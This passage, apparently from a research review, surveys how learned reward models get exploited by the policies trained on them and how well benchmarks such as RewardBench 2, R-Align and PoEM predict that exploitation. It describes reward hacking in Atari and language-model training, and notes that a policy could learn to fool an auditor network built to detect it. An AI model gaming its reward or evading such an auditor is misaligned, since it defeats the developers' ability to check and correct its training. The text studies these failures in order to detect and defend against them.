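The reward model with the sensible map did not train agents any better than the one that relied on the score. Removing the score display made the Seaquest predictions much noisier, yet the agent still reached more than half the score achieved with the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods can reveal what a reward model responds to, but not how an agent trained on it will behave. They also warn that such methods can create a false sense of security.

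In the T-REX experiments, checking which parts of the screen affected the predicted reward did not reliably reveal exploitation. The researchers covered small patches of the screen one at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the remaining bricks mattered most, and the ball and paddle had some influence. In Pong, it was mainly the ball, which gives no hint that the learned reward favoured long, undecided games. In Hero, the reward model responded to the player's character and to a wall that a bomb had failed to destroy. Both are relevant to the game, but the agent scored 0. In Enduro, the reward model responded partly to the odometer, which the researchers had not masked, yet that agent was one of the clearest successes.

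### How well do accuracy tests predict the trained policy?

Developers of language models usually test a reward model by checking whether it prefers the better answer in a fixed set of examples. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such a test predicts the reward model's performance in later use. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones.

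The benchmark predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates. But choosing among 16 answers is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 by the formula Gao and colleagues used.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Low scores roughly identified the poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they had started from a different language model than the policy had. The researchers consider a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They reported results for the best saved version of each policy,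 which would hide a decline late in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about overoptimisation.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found an even weaker relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward. It trained four language models on 13 reward models each, with another reward model as the judge. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

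One reason is that an accuracy test counts every mistake equally. Training makes an answer more likely only if its reward is above the policy's current average, so slightly overrating a terrible answer may do no harm. A mistake even helped in one simulation, where the best answer was worth 1, a more common one 0.8 and all others −1. A policy trained on these true rewards stalled on the common answer. When the reward model wrongly gave that answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

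Mistakes about very unlikely answers also have little effect at first. But the proof requires these answers to be exponentially less likely the longer training lasts. A mistake that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a long one, which fits the late declines Gao and colleagues measured.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. This version usually predicted the results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason for the gap. During training, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers, which may differ greatly from those in the benchmark.

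Tests designed for a particular use have done somewhat better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks whether reward models can judge answers for individual users. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.37 with the ranking of the policies trained on them by PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks.

The best recent result comes from *R-Align* (2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The accuracy of their choices only weakly predicted the performance of the policies trained with them. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on one dataset. This test cannot be applied to a reward model that outputs only a number.

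### Looking for exploits directly

An alternative is to predict the policy itself. *PoEM* (2026) does this by combining policies already trained on other reward models. It used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict one trained on a larger model from the same family, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to the target policy than a second policy trained on the same large reward model was. People could check the predicted answers for exploits before training the policy. But the five smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one, and the method would be less useful for a reward unlike earlier ones.

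*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one policy to search for exploits in a frozen reward model, while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. When the real policy trains, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers. The policy could learn to fool the auditor too, as happened with the classifier that Tien and colleagues used to keep robots close to their training data.

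*IR³* (2026) instead infers the reward that a trained language model seems to be maximising, and breaks that reward into readable features. More than 90% of the answers flagged using these features were real exploits. This figure, the precision, does not measure how many exploits were missed, which matters more when deciding whether a policy is safe to use.
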